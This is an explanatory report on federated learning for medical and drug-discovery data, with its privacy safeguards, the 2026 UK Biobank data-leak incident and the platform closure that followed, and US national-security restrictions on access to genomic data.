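Federated learning trains one model across many sites, which exchange model updates instead of data. A simple OHDSI query needs only one round of computation, but training needs many, because each round changes the model slightly and the next round starts from the result. Two large trials finished in 2022, one among hospitals and one among rival drug companies. Both produced better models than the partners had started with, though the drug companies gained much less.

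### Federated averaging

The best-known method is federated averaging, which Google researchers proposed in 2017. A central server sends every site a copy of the same model. Each site trains its copy on its own records, often for one full pass, and returns the new parameters, the numbers that make up the model. The server averages the sites' parameters, usually giving more weight to sites with more patients, and sends the result back for the next round. If site *k* has *n*ₖ of the *n* patients and returns the value *θ*ₖ for one parameter, the new shared value is

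*θ* = (*n*₁/*n*)*θ*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*θ*₂ + …

Suppose three sites with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients return the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for one parameter. Weighted by number of patients, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.53. A simple average would be 0.43, because it would give the smallest site as much influence as the largest. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model, which may have millions.

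If each site calculates one correction from all its records and the server then averages them, the result is exactly the same as a correction calculated from the merged records. Sites that train for longer between averages need to communicate less, but their copies of the model become more different, and averaging several good models can produce a worse one.

### Brain scans from six continents

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Glioblastoma affects about 3 people in 100,000, so no single hospital sees many cases. Surgeons need to know how far the tumour's core extends, and radiotherapists need to know how far the whole tumour extends.

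Pati and colleagues began with a model trained on 231 public cases from 16 sites, then improved it by federated averaging. They describe the final model as based on 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. That total includes the 16 public sites and six more held back for testing, so 49 sites trained the model on their own private scans. Training ran for 73 rounds, but the model did not improve noticeably after round 42, according to their preprint.

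The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their volumes. A perfect match scores 1. On test cases from the participating hospitals, the public model scored 0.62 for the tumour core. The final model scored 33% higher, which implies a score of about 0.82. At the six held-back sites the gain was 27%, which is stronger evidence because the model had not been trained on scans from those hospitals. For the whole tumour, the detailed results show a gain of 16% in both tests, although the paper's abstract gives 23%.

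These gains are large partly because the public model was trained on so few cases. An intermediate model, based on 2,471 patients at 35 sites, was not significantly worse than the final one. Its results already matched the experts' about as well as the experts' match each other, which left little room for improvement. The team also had the four largest hospitals each train the public model separately, and the four models combined did about as well as the final one. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few dozen sites, and a large cancer centre may gain much less from joining than a small hospital.

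The study had no model trained on merged scans for comparison. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that models from federated training were almost as accurate as models trained on merged data.

### Ten rival drug companies

MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with European public funding, applied the method to trade secrets. Drug companies test millions of molecules for effects on the body and keep most of the results secret. *MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the project's results, reports that the ten companies together had more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules.

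The companies did not want to reveal even which properties they were testing for, so the engineers split the model in two. All ten companies trained a common "trunk", which learned to describe molecules. Each company also kept a private "head", which used that description to predict the results of the company's own tests. The companies combined their updates after every training step instead of waiting for a full pass through the data.

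All ten companies got better models than they could have trained alone. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) report in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the models typically improved by 4% at classifying molecules as active or inactive and by 2% at predicting the strength of an effect. The range of molecules for which a model could make confident predictions grew by about 10%.

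The first two percentages measure how much of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one was closed by joint training. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that the companies' own classification models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. For a company with a score of 0.70, closing 4% of the 0.30 gap raises the score to 0.712. This is a small gain from the largest pool of such data ever assembled, though the gains were markedly higher for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. Computing in the third year cost about $1.19 million, or $119,000 per company, so even a small improvement could pay for itself if it prevented a few failed experiments.

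The benefits were also uneven, and companies that contributed little data gained more. Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, said in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." An alliance that wants to keep the members with the most data may have to compensate them in some other way.

### Projects since 2025

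In March 2026, the atomCAT consortium published *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues, 2026), a study of anal cancer, a rare disease. The consortium trained models on data from 1,428 patients at 14 centres in Europe and Australia, then tested them on data from 277 patients at two other centres. For comparison, it trained the same kind of model on data from the 210 patients at a single centre. The table shows how often each model correctly ranked two patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

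| Outcome | One centre | 14 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Control of the tumour at its original site | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| No spread to distant organs | 0.62 | 0.79 |

For this type of statistical model, which has only a few parameters, the federated calculation gives essentially the same answer as merging the data would. The study mostly confirmed risk factors that doctors already suspected, such as tumour size, but it is good evidence that hospitals can study a rare cancer together without exchanging records.

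Drug companies have moved on to protein structure. OpenFold3 is an open-source model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Five companies, including AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, jointly trained it further on their secret structures in under ten weeks, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Apheris sells the software they used, so it has an interest in stressing the speed. Its page *FEDERATED NETWORK* lists press reports on the results from September 2026.

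Through TuneLab, Eli Lilly lets smaller companies use its models if they allow Lilly to train those models on their data. More than 600 companies applied after TuneLab launched in 2025, and Lilly had accepted about 50 by April 2026. Five other companies are testing federated training for antibodies and similar drugs in a pilot called FAITE.

Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, doubts that more complex federated learning is the best next step. He told Amsen that existing data cover too narrow a range of molecules, and that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that does this. The argument is persuasive for molecules, which a laboratory can test on demand, but it doesn't help with rare diseases, where the small number of patients limits how much new data anyone can collect.

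### How an update can expose a record

An update is calculated from the records, and an attacker can sometimes reverse the calculation. For example, a simple model might predict a risk by multiplying a patient's age and blood pressure each by a weight, then adding the results to a constant. Standard training on one patient's record changes the constant in proportion to the prediction error, and each weight in proportion to the error times the patient's value. If the constant changes by 0.02, the age weight by 1.2 and the blood pressure weight by 2.8, anyone who sees the update can divide the two weight changes by 0.02 to get the patient's age, 60, and blood pressure, 140.

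Real updates combine data from many patients over many training steps, which makes reconstruction much harder. But an attacker may only need to know whether a particular record was used. In tests for MELLODDY, this kind of attack, called membership inference, was more than 90% accurate on a single company's update. A rival could have used it to learn which molecules the company was working on. Federated training also gives an attacker more chances than a finished model does, because the attacker can watch the model change from round to round (Scheibner, Raisaro et al., 2021, *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

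### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each site's update from the server but still lets the server calculate the total. Every pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the earlier example, the three sites' weighted contributions are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.36. Suppose the first and second sites share the number 5, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 7. They then send:

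- Site 1: 0.02 + 5 + 2 = 7.02
- Site 2: 0.15 − 5 + 7 = 2.15
- Site 3: 0.36 − 2 − 7 = −8.64

Any one of these numbers reveals nothing useful to the server, but they add up to 0.53, the correct average. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a far larger range. MELLODDY added another secret number, shared among all the companies but hidden from the server, so that the server could not read the total either.

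This barely reduces accuracy, but every site has to generate and add a random number for each parameter in every round. To save time, the MELLODDY companies sent only a random selection of their parameters each round, and all of them used the same selection. All ten also had to stay connected throughout, because the random numbers don't cancel if one site drops out.

A participant can still test the combined update and discover that someone used a certain molecule, though not who. But if one company leaves, comparing the totals before and after may reveal what it had contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contractual rule that partners may join or leave only in groups. The method also gives no protection when there are only two partners, since each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's, so a project between two allies would need a different method.

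### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the total itself. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*,

Pr[result from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from *D*′ is in *S*]

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 3 by a factor of at most about 20. To provide this guarantee during training, a site caps how far any one patient's data can shift the update, then adds random noise in proportion to the cap.

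The noise does not depend on the number of patients, so it is 100 times larger in an average over 30 patients than in an average over 3,000. Rare disease studies therefore lose the most accuracy. Noise also increases if sites don't trust the server, because each site must then add enough to protect itself. With ten sites, the total contains about √10, or 3.2, times as much noise as it would if a trusted server added it once at the end. Secure aggregation can avoid most of this extra noise because it hides each site's individual update, so each site needs to add only a small share.

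MELLODDY's engineers rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much, and relied instead on secure aggregation and contracts. Typical gains were only 2 to 4%, so a small loss of accuracy could have cancelled them.

Another approach is to encrypt the updates so the server can calculate with them without decrypting them, and to split the key among the sites. Scheibner and colleagues favour this because it requires noise only in the final result. They accept that some forms of this encryption are still too slow for practical use, but argue that combining it with other cryptographic methods makes it workable.

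### The US–UK prize challenges

The US and UK governments tested such combinations in joint prize challenges in 2022 and 2023. Teams built federated systems either to detect financial crime in payments or to predict who would be infected in a pandemic. The organisers supplied artificial data, and separate teams then attacked the finalists' systems.

A Carnegie Mellon University team won the US prize for the pandemic task. Each site in its system trained its own model with differential privacy, while a penalty pulled the models towards their common average. The team found that a moderate pull could work better than either a single shared model or no sharing at all, because it averaged out some of the noise but still let the models differ between sites. The winning entries showed that a system can protect privacy strongly and still make useful predictions. But the challenges used artificial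 data, which are cleaner than hospital records, and did not test whether real institutions could agree to run such a system.

### Bad updates and mismatched records

Even a small site can ruin a shared model. If the smallest site in the example returned 20 instead of 0.2, the average would rise from 0.53 to 2.51. A server that sees each update could reject this one as implausible, but secure aggregation hides individual updates. Partners therefore have to give up either secrecy or checking, or use more complex cryptography to keep both. MELLODDY's risk analysis assumed that no company would sabotage a model it wanted to use. This assumption is reasonable when all the companies need the result, but less so if one of them has been hacked.

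Honest mistakes are more common. In the brain tumour study, a hospital with 46 cases had outlined some tumours wrongly, and the team found out only after training had ended. The hospital contributed too few cases to do visible harm, but nobody knows how much better the model would have been without the errors. If the data had been merged, the coordinators could have looked at the scans.

Differences between sites can also reduce accuracy, even when every record is correct. The small site in the example has a local value of 0.2, perhaps because its patients are older, but receives a model set to 0.53. Private heads, as in MELLODDY, and separate local models, as in the Carnegie Mellon system, can reduce this problem.

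Much of the work is making the records match. Torrents and colleagues give the example of three datasets that label breast tumours "BRCA", "invasive breast cancer" and "invasive ductal adenocarcinoma", which may or may not mean the same disease. A federated program can't resolve this, so staff at each site have to. atomCAT wrote a data dictionary to standardise its records but still had to leave out HIV and HPV status, both relevant to anal cancer, because too many centres had not recorded them consistently.

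Pati and colleagues also had to satisfy each hospital's security officers, test every connection and answer many emails and calls. They warn that without better automation this effort will remain "a huge roadblock".

### Custody, law and ownership

Federated training largely solves the problem of custody because each site keeps its own records, which also lets staff check them against the original files. But a site that leaves can't remove what the model has already learned from its data.

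The legal position is less settled. Every atomCAT centre needed approval from an ethics committee or an equivalent body, as for an ordinary study. Scheibner and colleagues write that unprotected updates could count as personal data under the GDPR, in which case a European hospital sending them to the NIH might face the same transfer rules as if it were sending patient records. They argue that properly encrypted updates are anonymous, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on this until a regulator agrees.

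The contract determines who owns the trained model. Each MELLODDY company received the common trunk and kept its own head. TuneLab's models belong to Lilly. AlQuraishi, who leads OpenFold3's development at Columbia University, told Amsen that the companies' training would improve the public tool for everyone. An interview in Drug Discovery Online (2025) included a promise to make the model's performance public, which is a weaker commitment than releasing the weights. Partners who sell a joint model must also divide the income, and secure aggregation makes it hard to measure each partner's contribution.

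MELLODDY had the most thorough audit of any of these projects. An outside firm examined the whole platform, each company's security experts reviewed the findings, and at least three companies had to approve every later change to the code. This is a useful precedent for partners who don't fully trust each other. But the audit covered only the software, and no company could inspect another's data for accuracy.

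## The UK Biobank data offered for sale in 2026

Partners in a federated project never receive each other's records, but UK Biobank spent twelve years sending copies of its records to approved researchers around the world. It moved most of them to its own online platform only in 2024. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site offered its participants' data for sale.

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 people in Britain between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits, gave biological samples, and agreed that researchers at universities or companies in any country could use their coded data for health research in the public interest. Most of what is known about the incident comes from an Oversight Committee, whose findings UK Biobank (2026) published on 4 June. The committee was not fully independent. Its chair, Bernard Taylor, also heads UK Biobank's audit and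 information governance committees, and its secretary was the organisation's general counsel, who had helped manage the incident. An outside risk expert advised the committee.

### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, the Alibaba marketplace where consumers sell to each other. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Some also mentioned other health databases, including Finland's FinnGen and the NIH's All of Us. Three listings appeared to offer records of individual UK Biobank participants.

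UK Biobank could trace these records because it can match participant codes to the project that received them. Even a screenshot of a few codes can reveal which project the data came from.

| What the seller offered | Project the data came from | The hospital's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tables on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a registered colleague's login |
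| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant codes | Screenshot: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, working with China-Japan Union Hospital. Dataset: Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None |
| Tables with some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee outside the project used a registered researcher's account |

The project leader in Beijing contacted the seller of the second listing, examined the dataset and reported that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank agreed and traced the dataset to the Shanghai project, but the codes in the screenshot belonged to the Beijing project, and nobody has explained how they got there. UK Biobank banned both hospitals in the Beijing project but may reconsider when it finishes investigating. The committee's summary includes UK Biobank's belief that, in all three cases, someone altered data on the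 platform and then exported them, but the detailed account of the second listing does not support that conclusion.

The explanations for the other two listings come from the project leaders, and UK Biobank could not verify them independently. A hospital that wants to protect its other projects also has a reason to blame one unregistered person. By June, UK Biobank had begun to review the platform's activity logs, which might settle part of the question, but they go back only to mid-2024 and may be incomplete. The committee also did not know the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit.

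Both UK Biobank and the government believe that nobody bought the data. *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Ian Murray, the technology minister, told Parliament that the vendor, apparently meaning Alibaba, did not think there had been any purchases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Xianyu carries only the advertisement. Sellers deliver data by other means, such as a cloud drive, so a private deal might leave no trace on the site. At least one seller could deliver real participant records. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets linked to listings, and one held such records, from the Tongji project. The other four contained only public statistics.

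A second anonymous message, received on 25 April, accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches data analysis, of using participant records without permission. UK Biobank could not link the sample it received to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University. UK Biobank was still investigating in June.

### The missing output check

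When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it checked each applicant and project, had the applicant's institution sign a three-year contract, and then let the researchers download a coded dataset. The institution promised to keep the data secure, not to pass them on, and to delete them at the end.

Whole-genome files were too large to send to researchers, so UK Biobank used £20 million from the Wellcome Trust to commission an online platform, which opened to all researchers in September 2021. The US company DNAnexus runs it on cloud servers in Britain. The genomes never left the platform, but researchers could still download most other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data.

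From then on, UK Biobank marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had created themselves. Someone could therefore open a marked table, change it slightly, save it as a new file without the mark, and download it as a "result". The contract prohibited this and compulsory training warned against it, but nobody inspected the files before they left. DNAnexus monitored downloads for suspicious activity but could flag a problem only afterwards, whereas a reviewer at Genomics England would have looked at the file first.

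UK Biobank said that it followed the Five Safes. For "safe outputs", it relied on reviewing researchers' publications, which doesn't catch files that never appear in a paper. The British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential had pointed out this gap in March in its *Annex 4* (2026). It described the platform as "seemingly without output checking" and complained that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. The group is a fierce critic of UK Biobank's leaders, but the incident proved it right about output checking within weeks.

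UK Biobank also knew about the gap. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs England's health service, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until the platform had an output check. It set no such condition for the hospital diagnoses and other data already there.

UK Biobank had not acted sooner mainly because of the scale of the task. It estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it decided to build an automated system. It worked on the specification during 2025 and began looking for suppliers in February 2026, two months before the listings came to light. One tender notice, UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), describes two scores. The first rates how much a file reveals about individuals and marks it red, amber or green. The second rates the researcher's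 credibility and determines how staff review amber files. The first score should catch a disguised table of participants, but the second would be of little use against someone with a borrowed login, because it would rate the account's real owner.

Trained AI models will be harder to check than tables. The committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records, and wants a faster review of the problem.

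### Copies outside the platform

An output check cannot protect copies of the data made years ago. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded participants' records. About 3,000 of those projects were still running, and UK Biobank let them keep their copies until their contracts ended. Around 1,200 were still running in April 2026, and the last will finish in April 2027. About 200 institutions also have exemptions from the platform rule, which UK Biobank created after imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. medConfidential complains that UK Biobank has not told participants which projects are exempt.

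The most worrying figure is the roughly 700 institutions whose contracts have expired and that had not confirmed deleting their data. The contracts allow UK Biobank to audit institutions, and the committee recommends doing so where the risk is highest, but an auditor is unlikely to find a copy on a former student's laptop.

Researchers had already put some copies on the public internet by accident. Journals commonly require scientists to publish their analysis code, and many scientists do so on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder can publish participants' records along with the code. On 14 March 2026, a month before the anonymous tip, the *Guardian* reported dozens of such exposures. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data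 accidentally published online*. UK Biobank confirmed that researchers had sometimes published data unintentionally.

*Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a *BMJ* editorial by Rocher and Morley (2026), reports that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. In June, Rocher said there had been hundreds of public leaks in the past year. The two figures need not conflict, since one notice can cover several files. A takedown removes a file only from the site hosting it, and people may already have saved copies.

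In the experience of Desai and colleagues, most breaches by academics are mistakes. The GitHub leaks fit that pattern, but the Xianyu listings don't, because the sellers tried to profit from the data. Moving researchers to a platform with an output check would help with both problems, since a researcher with no local copy can't sell the data or upload it by accident.

### Who learned of the incident, and when

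UK Biobank's staff reacted quickly, but the news reached its board and participants slowly.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the incident |
|---|---|
| 14 April | UK Biobank's incident team, within an hour of the email |
| 15 April | Rory Collins, the chief executive |
| 17 April | The data protection regulator, the ICO |
| 20 April | A board committee that included the chairman, then the government |
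| 21 April | The full board |
| 23 April | Parliament, researchers and the public |
| 28 April to 7 May | Participants, by individual email or letter |

The regulator therefore heard four days before the full board did. Government help clearly sped up the removal of the listings. UK Biobank had written to Alibaba by 17 April, but it asked ministers for help on 20 April. By the next morning, the listings it had reported to them seemed to have gone. A few new ones appeared and also came down, and Alibaba set up automatic searches to catch others.

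UK Biobank and ministers agreed not to tell participants about the incident before telling Parliament, so many learned of it from the news. UK Biobank's systems did not allow staff to prepare and send a mass email on the same day, and staff spread about 313,000 emails over four days to avoid spam filters and cope with the replies. Another 112,000 people had to wait for a letter, and the last letters went out 23 days after the tip. The committee concluded that this timing upset participants more than anything else.

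Few participants left. By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw, 158 had confirmed it, and another 109 had not yet decided. The confirmed withdrawals were roughly one in 2,700 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers' access had led to 166 withdrawals, and reports about insurance companies to 31. The low number is good for the study's scientific value, but it is weaker evidence of trust. A participant who is angry about the leak may see little point in leaving, because withdrawal cannot recall a copy already taken.

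The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. Two address the delays by requiring that board members hear of a serious incident within 24 hours and that UK Biobank be able to contact every participant on the same day. Three concern access to data and require a full review of the rules, the removal of old copies and an output check on the platform. The others are an outside review of UK Biobank's systems, a dedicated security team, research on re-identification, and a new decision by the board on how much risk to accept.

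The security team may matter as much as the output check. UK Biobank already paid a contractor to search the internet for its data, but the contractor missed every listing. The risk expert warned that UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the anonymous tip.

It is less clear what will deter the next seller. UK Biobank banned the individuals and institutions it held responsible, and the ICO began to examine whether someone outside the organisation had committed a crime. A ban hurts a hospital that depends on the data, but it has little effect on a temporary employee who has already left. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the institutions should perhaps pay for the new output check, but a British charity would struggle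 to collect money from a hospital in China.

### From a short pause to a long closure

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, stopped all analyses in progress and notified 28,582 researchers. It told them to expect access again in early May. The first plan was to limit the size of files researchers could export and to review exports daily, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*.

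A size limit alone would have been a weak safeguard. A table showing whether each of 500,000 people has each of ten diseases contains 5 million yes-or-no answers. At one bit per answer, it fits into 625 kilobytes, less than many photographs. UK Biobank soon decided it needed a proper output check before anyone could take out results.

In the summer, Collins announced a phased reopening from September. Researchers would first be able to run analyses but not download anything. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027 (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions: outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the public bodies that supply health records must approve, and each institution must have completed its training, reports and deletions. In July, the Department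 of Health and Social Care published the government's expectations for access to genomes in *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

The platform did not reopen in September as planned. On 22 October, Collins said that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed the platform's security, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported this on 13 November in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By then, the platform had been closed for almost seven months.

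The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's invitation to a user meeting on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). It refers to "the dataset reopening" and lists an update from a UK Biobank trainer on the staged return, but it gives no date for the return and does not mention anyone who has regained access.

UK Biobank also closed applications for new projects and hoped to accept them again in late 2026. It does not expect to release new data until the first half of 2027, according to *When will there be any new data releases?* (UK Biobank, 2026).

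### The cost to researchers in allied countries

UK Biobank has published no estimate of the closure's effect by country, though it clearly affected many of Britain's allies. Researchers in about 60 countries have used the data, and applications from abroad, particularly the United States, rose sharply after UK Biobank added genetic data in 2016 and 2017. *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data* (Murray, 2026) gives the example of a study of chronic pain at McGill University in Canada.

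Researchers told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. Thomas said in June that PhD students and postdoctoral researchers were stuck and that work had "ground to a halt". UK Biobank waived storage charges and extended every project and its computing credits by six months. The extension was shorter than the closure, and it does not lengthen students' grants or postdoctoral contracts. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, warned that restricting data delays discoveries and slows progress for patients, and that this harm is rarely visible.

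The closure was also unfair, because it was hardest on users of the more secure system, including many in allied countries who had followed the rules. Researchers who had moved to the platform lost access to their data, while those who still held older downloads could presumably keep working on them under their contracts. If the platform had been able to block all downloads but keep analyses running, as UK Biobank later planned for the first phase, most platform users could have continued their work. International data holders should build in such a setting before they need it.

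Imaging research may suffer permanently. Thomas argues that people who develop new ways to analyse scans must work with the images directly, and that the platform can't feasibly support models that can take months to build and run. Thomas says this work will stop without exemptions. Rocher wants tighter controls instead, using systems like OpenSAFELY, a British platform that sends researchers' code to patient records. This is safer for statistical work, but it would probably suit imaging specialists even less, because they need to look at the scans to see where a method fails.

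### Whether someone could identify a participant

UK Biobank considers re-identification unlikely. Before releasing data, it removes names, exact birth dates, health service numbers and rare occupations. It usually gives a participant's location only to within a one-kilometre square, and it blurs the faces in brain scans. In March, Collins told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026) that after 14 years there was no evidence that anyone had been "unwillingly identified".

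The committee expressed this record as a rate of less than one in 500,000 over 14 years. The rate counts only cases that UK Biobank heard about, so it does not measure the risk. The NIH's argument for publishing summary results had the same weakness, and individual records reveal far more than summaries.

The *Guardian* tested the risk with a volunteer participant, who gave a reporter some specific health information. Comparing it with exposed UK Biobank data produced a match. Rocher says that two facts can be enough to identify someone. UK Biobank does not count this case because the participant cooperated. But the match depended on the health information, which a former partner, a colleague or a journalist might know without asking the participant.

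A rough calculation shows why a birth month and the date of an operation can be enough to identify a participant. If 500,000 participants were born evenly over 30 years, or 360 months, about 1,400 of them share any given birth month. If 5% had a certain operation during a 20-year period, that is about 70 people, with their operations spread over about 7,300 days. The chance that anyone else in this group had the operation on the same day as the target is about 1%. Even if the searcher knows only the month of the operation, the target is the only match about three times in four. The searcher can then read every other diagnosis in that person's record.

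medConfidential puts the danger more strongly in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026): "if you know anything about someone you can read off the rest". That is an exaggeration, because the searcher needs a copy of the data and facts that are both distinctive and recorded in it. Rocher and Morley make the more careful claim that individuals are often vulnerable and that UK Biobank has played down the exposure. The example supports them. UK Biobank is on firmer ground about a stranger who wants to put names to all 500,000 records, since that would require outside information on a huge number of people.

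The committee's statements about whether participants could be identified are not quite consistent. In the letter introducing its findings, Taylor assures participants that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information". The committee later accepts that a determined person could identify someone by combining the records with public data, though not easily. It also says that a genome poses little practical risk because an attacker would need a matching sequence with a name attached. Genealogy databases weaken that argument, though the listings are not known to have included genomes.

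The committee concedes that "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" are lacking on the size of the risk. It wants UK Biobank and other health databases to commission outside research that takes account of participants' social media posts, rare diseases and the latest AI models, which may make such clues easier to connect. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses UK Biobank data, recommends repeating this research regularly, because a record that is hard to identify today may become easier to identify as the models improve.

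## National security limits on who may use genomic data

The United States barred institutions in China and five other countries from the NIH's controlled genomic databases a year before sellers offered UK Biobank's records on a Chinese shopping site. These newer limits depend on which government has power over the recipient, whereas the GDPR's transfer rules protect individuals' privacy. The US limits are aimed mainly at China, but allied researchers who hold American data must comply with them too.

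### How genomes became strategic assets

China restricts the export of genetic data and samples, unlike the Human Genome Project, which published its data openly. In 2018 the Chinese government sanctioned the drug company AstraZeneca and the Chinese sequencing company BGI for breaking its rules on genetic material, and in 2019 it tightened those rules. Exports now require a licence, and officials survey the country's genetic resources. Moreau (2026), in *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, writes that China treats genetic data as a strategic national asset and that almost none seems to leave without a licence. Moreau is a professor at the University of Leuven who studies the misuse of DNA and surveillance data.

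US intelligence officials issued public warnings in 2021 and 2022. They said that China was collecting Americans' health and genetic data by legal means, such as buying US companies and forming research partnerships, and by hacking. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, lists four kinds of harm that officials and experts fear:

- Economic: Chinese companies could develop drugs from American data while American companies get no Chinese data in return.
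- Intelligence: a foreign service could combine health data with other files to put pressure on officials, or recognise an undercover officer from traces of DNA.
- Privacy: a foreign government could single out members of an ethnic minority, or reveal a political candidate's genetic risk of a serious disease.
- Military: large genomic datasets could help a state develop new biological weapons.

The economic fear is the best founded, because large and diverse datasets help drug developers. The fear of blackmail is also plausible, but it applies more to medical records than to genomes. Moreau considers a leak of traceable records on mental illness or infections a much more concrete risk than a leaked sequence. The military fear is the most speculative. Three of the five experts GAO interviewed said a hostile state could design a pathogen to harm a particular ethnic group, but one of the three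 called this futuristic, and the NIH noted that scientists still dispute whether it is possible.

In Britain, the debate centred on BGI, which sells a prenatal test called NIFTY in many countries. A 2021 Reuters investigation found that BGI had shared genetic information with the Chinese government for population research, and British politicians asked for an inquiry. According to BioNews' *Genomics sector won't be designated critical infrastructure in UK*, the British government later decided not to designate genomics as critical national infrastructure, on the grounds that existing laws already provided the same controls.

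### The US rules in order

Executive Order 14117, which President Biden signed on 28 February 2024, directed the attorney general to name "countries of concern" and write rules to prevent them from obtaining Americans' sensitive data. It also told the health secretary to consider restricting grants that give those countries access to such data.

In April 2024, before any rule existed, the NIH told its data access committees to reject all new requests from countries of concern. The year before, researchers in those countries had made about 7% of some 47,200 requests, nearly all of them from China. The committees had approved about 78% of these, or roughly 2,600. The approval rate was much the same for other countries. The NIH told GAO that reviewing these requests took too much work and that it would probably have had to reject many of them anyway. Existing users could still renew their access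 for a time.

Since 8 April 2025, a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has prohibited or restricted deals that give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk data on US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Genomic data count as bulk when they cover more than 100 people. The threshold is 1,000 for other molecular data, such as protein measurements, and 10,000 for health records.

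The rule covers pseudonymised and encrypted records and, unlike the GDPR, anonymised ones too. It does so because, according to the executive order, new technology and large datasets increasingly allow countries of concern to re-identify people.

However, the rule exempts official US government business, anything done under a federal grant or contract, certain clinical trials, and the data that drug companies must submit to regulators. The rule therefore bars a company from selling 150 genomes to a firm in Beijing but allows a university to share 150,000 under an NIH grant. NIH (2025) explains that this exemption leaves each agency to write a security policy suited to its own research.

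The NIH has done so in several steps. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) turned the earlier instruction to committees into a public ban. Since 4 April 2025, institutions located in the six countries have been barred from using the NIH's controlled-access repositories or their data. Two more notices followed on 24 September 2025. One (NIH, 2025) sets common standards for the repositories, and its security requirements apply from 25 February 2026. A repository that can't meet them may move its data to one that can.

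The other notice concerns blood, tissue and other samples from US persons. Since 24 October 2025, anyone who holds samples collected or stored with current NIH funding may not send them, directly or indirectly, to a country of concern, even if nobody could identify the donor. There are three exceptions: when a law or international agreement requires or authorises the transfer, when the donor requests it for their own medical care, and when the foreign laboratory has a skill that is unavailable elsewhere. For the last exception, the donor must also consent and the research must be urgent.

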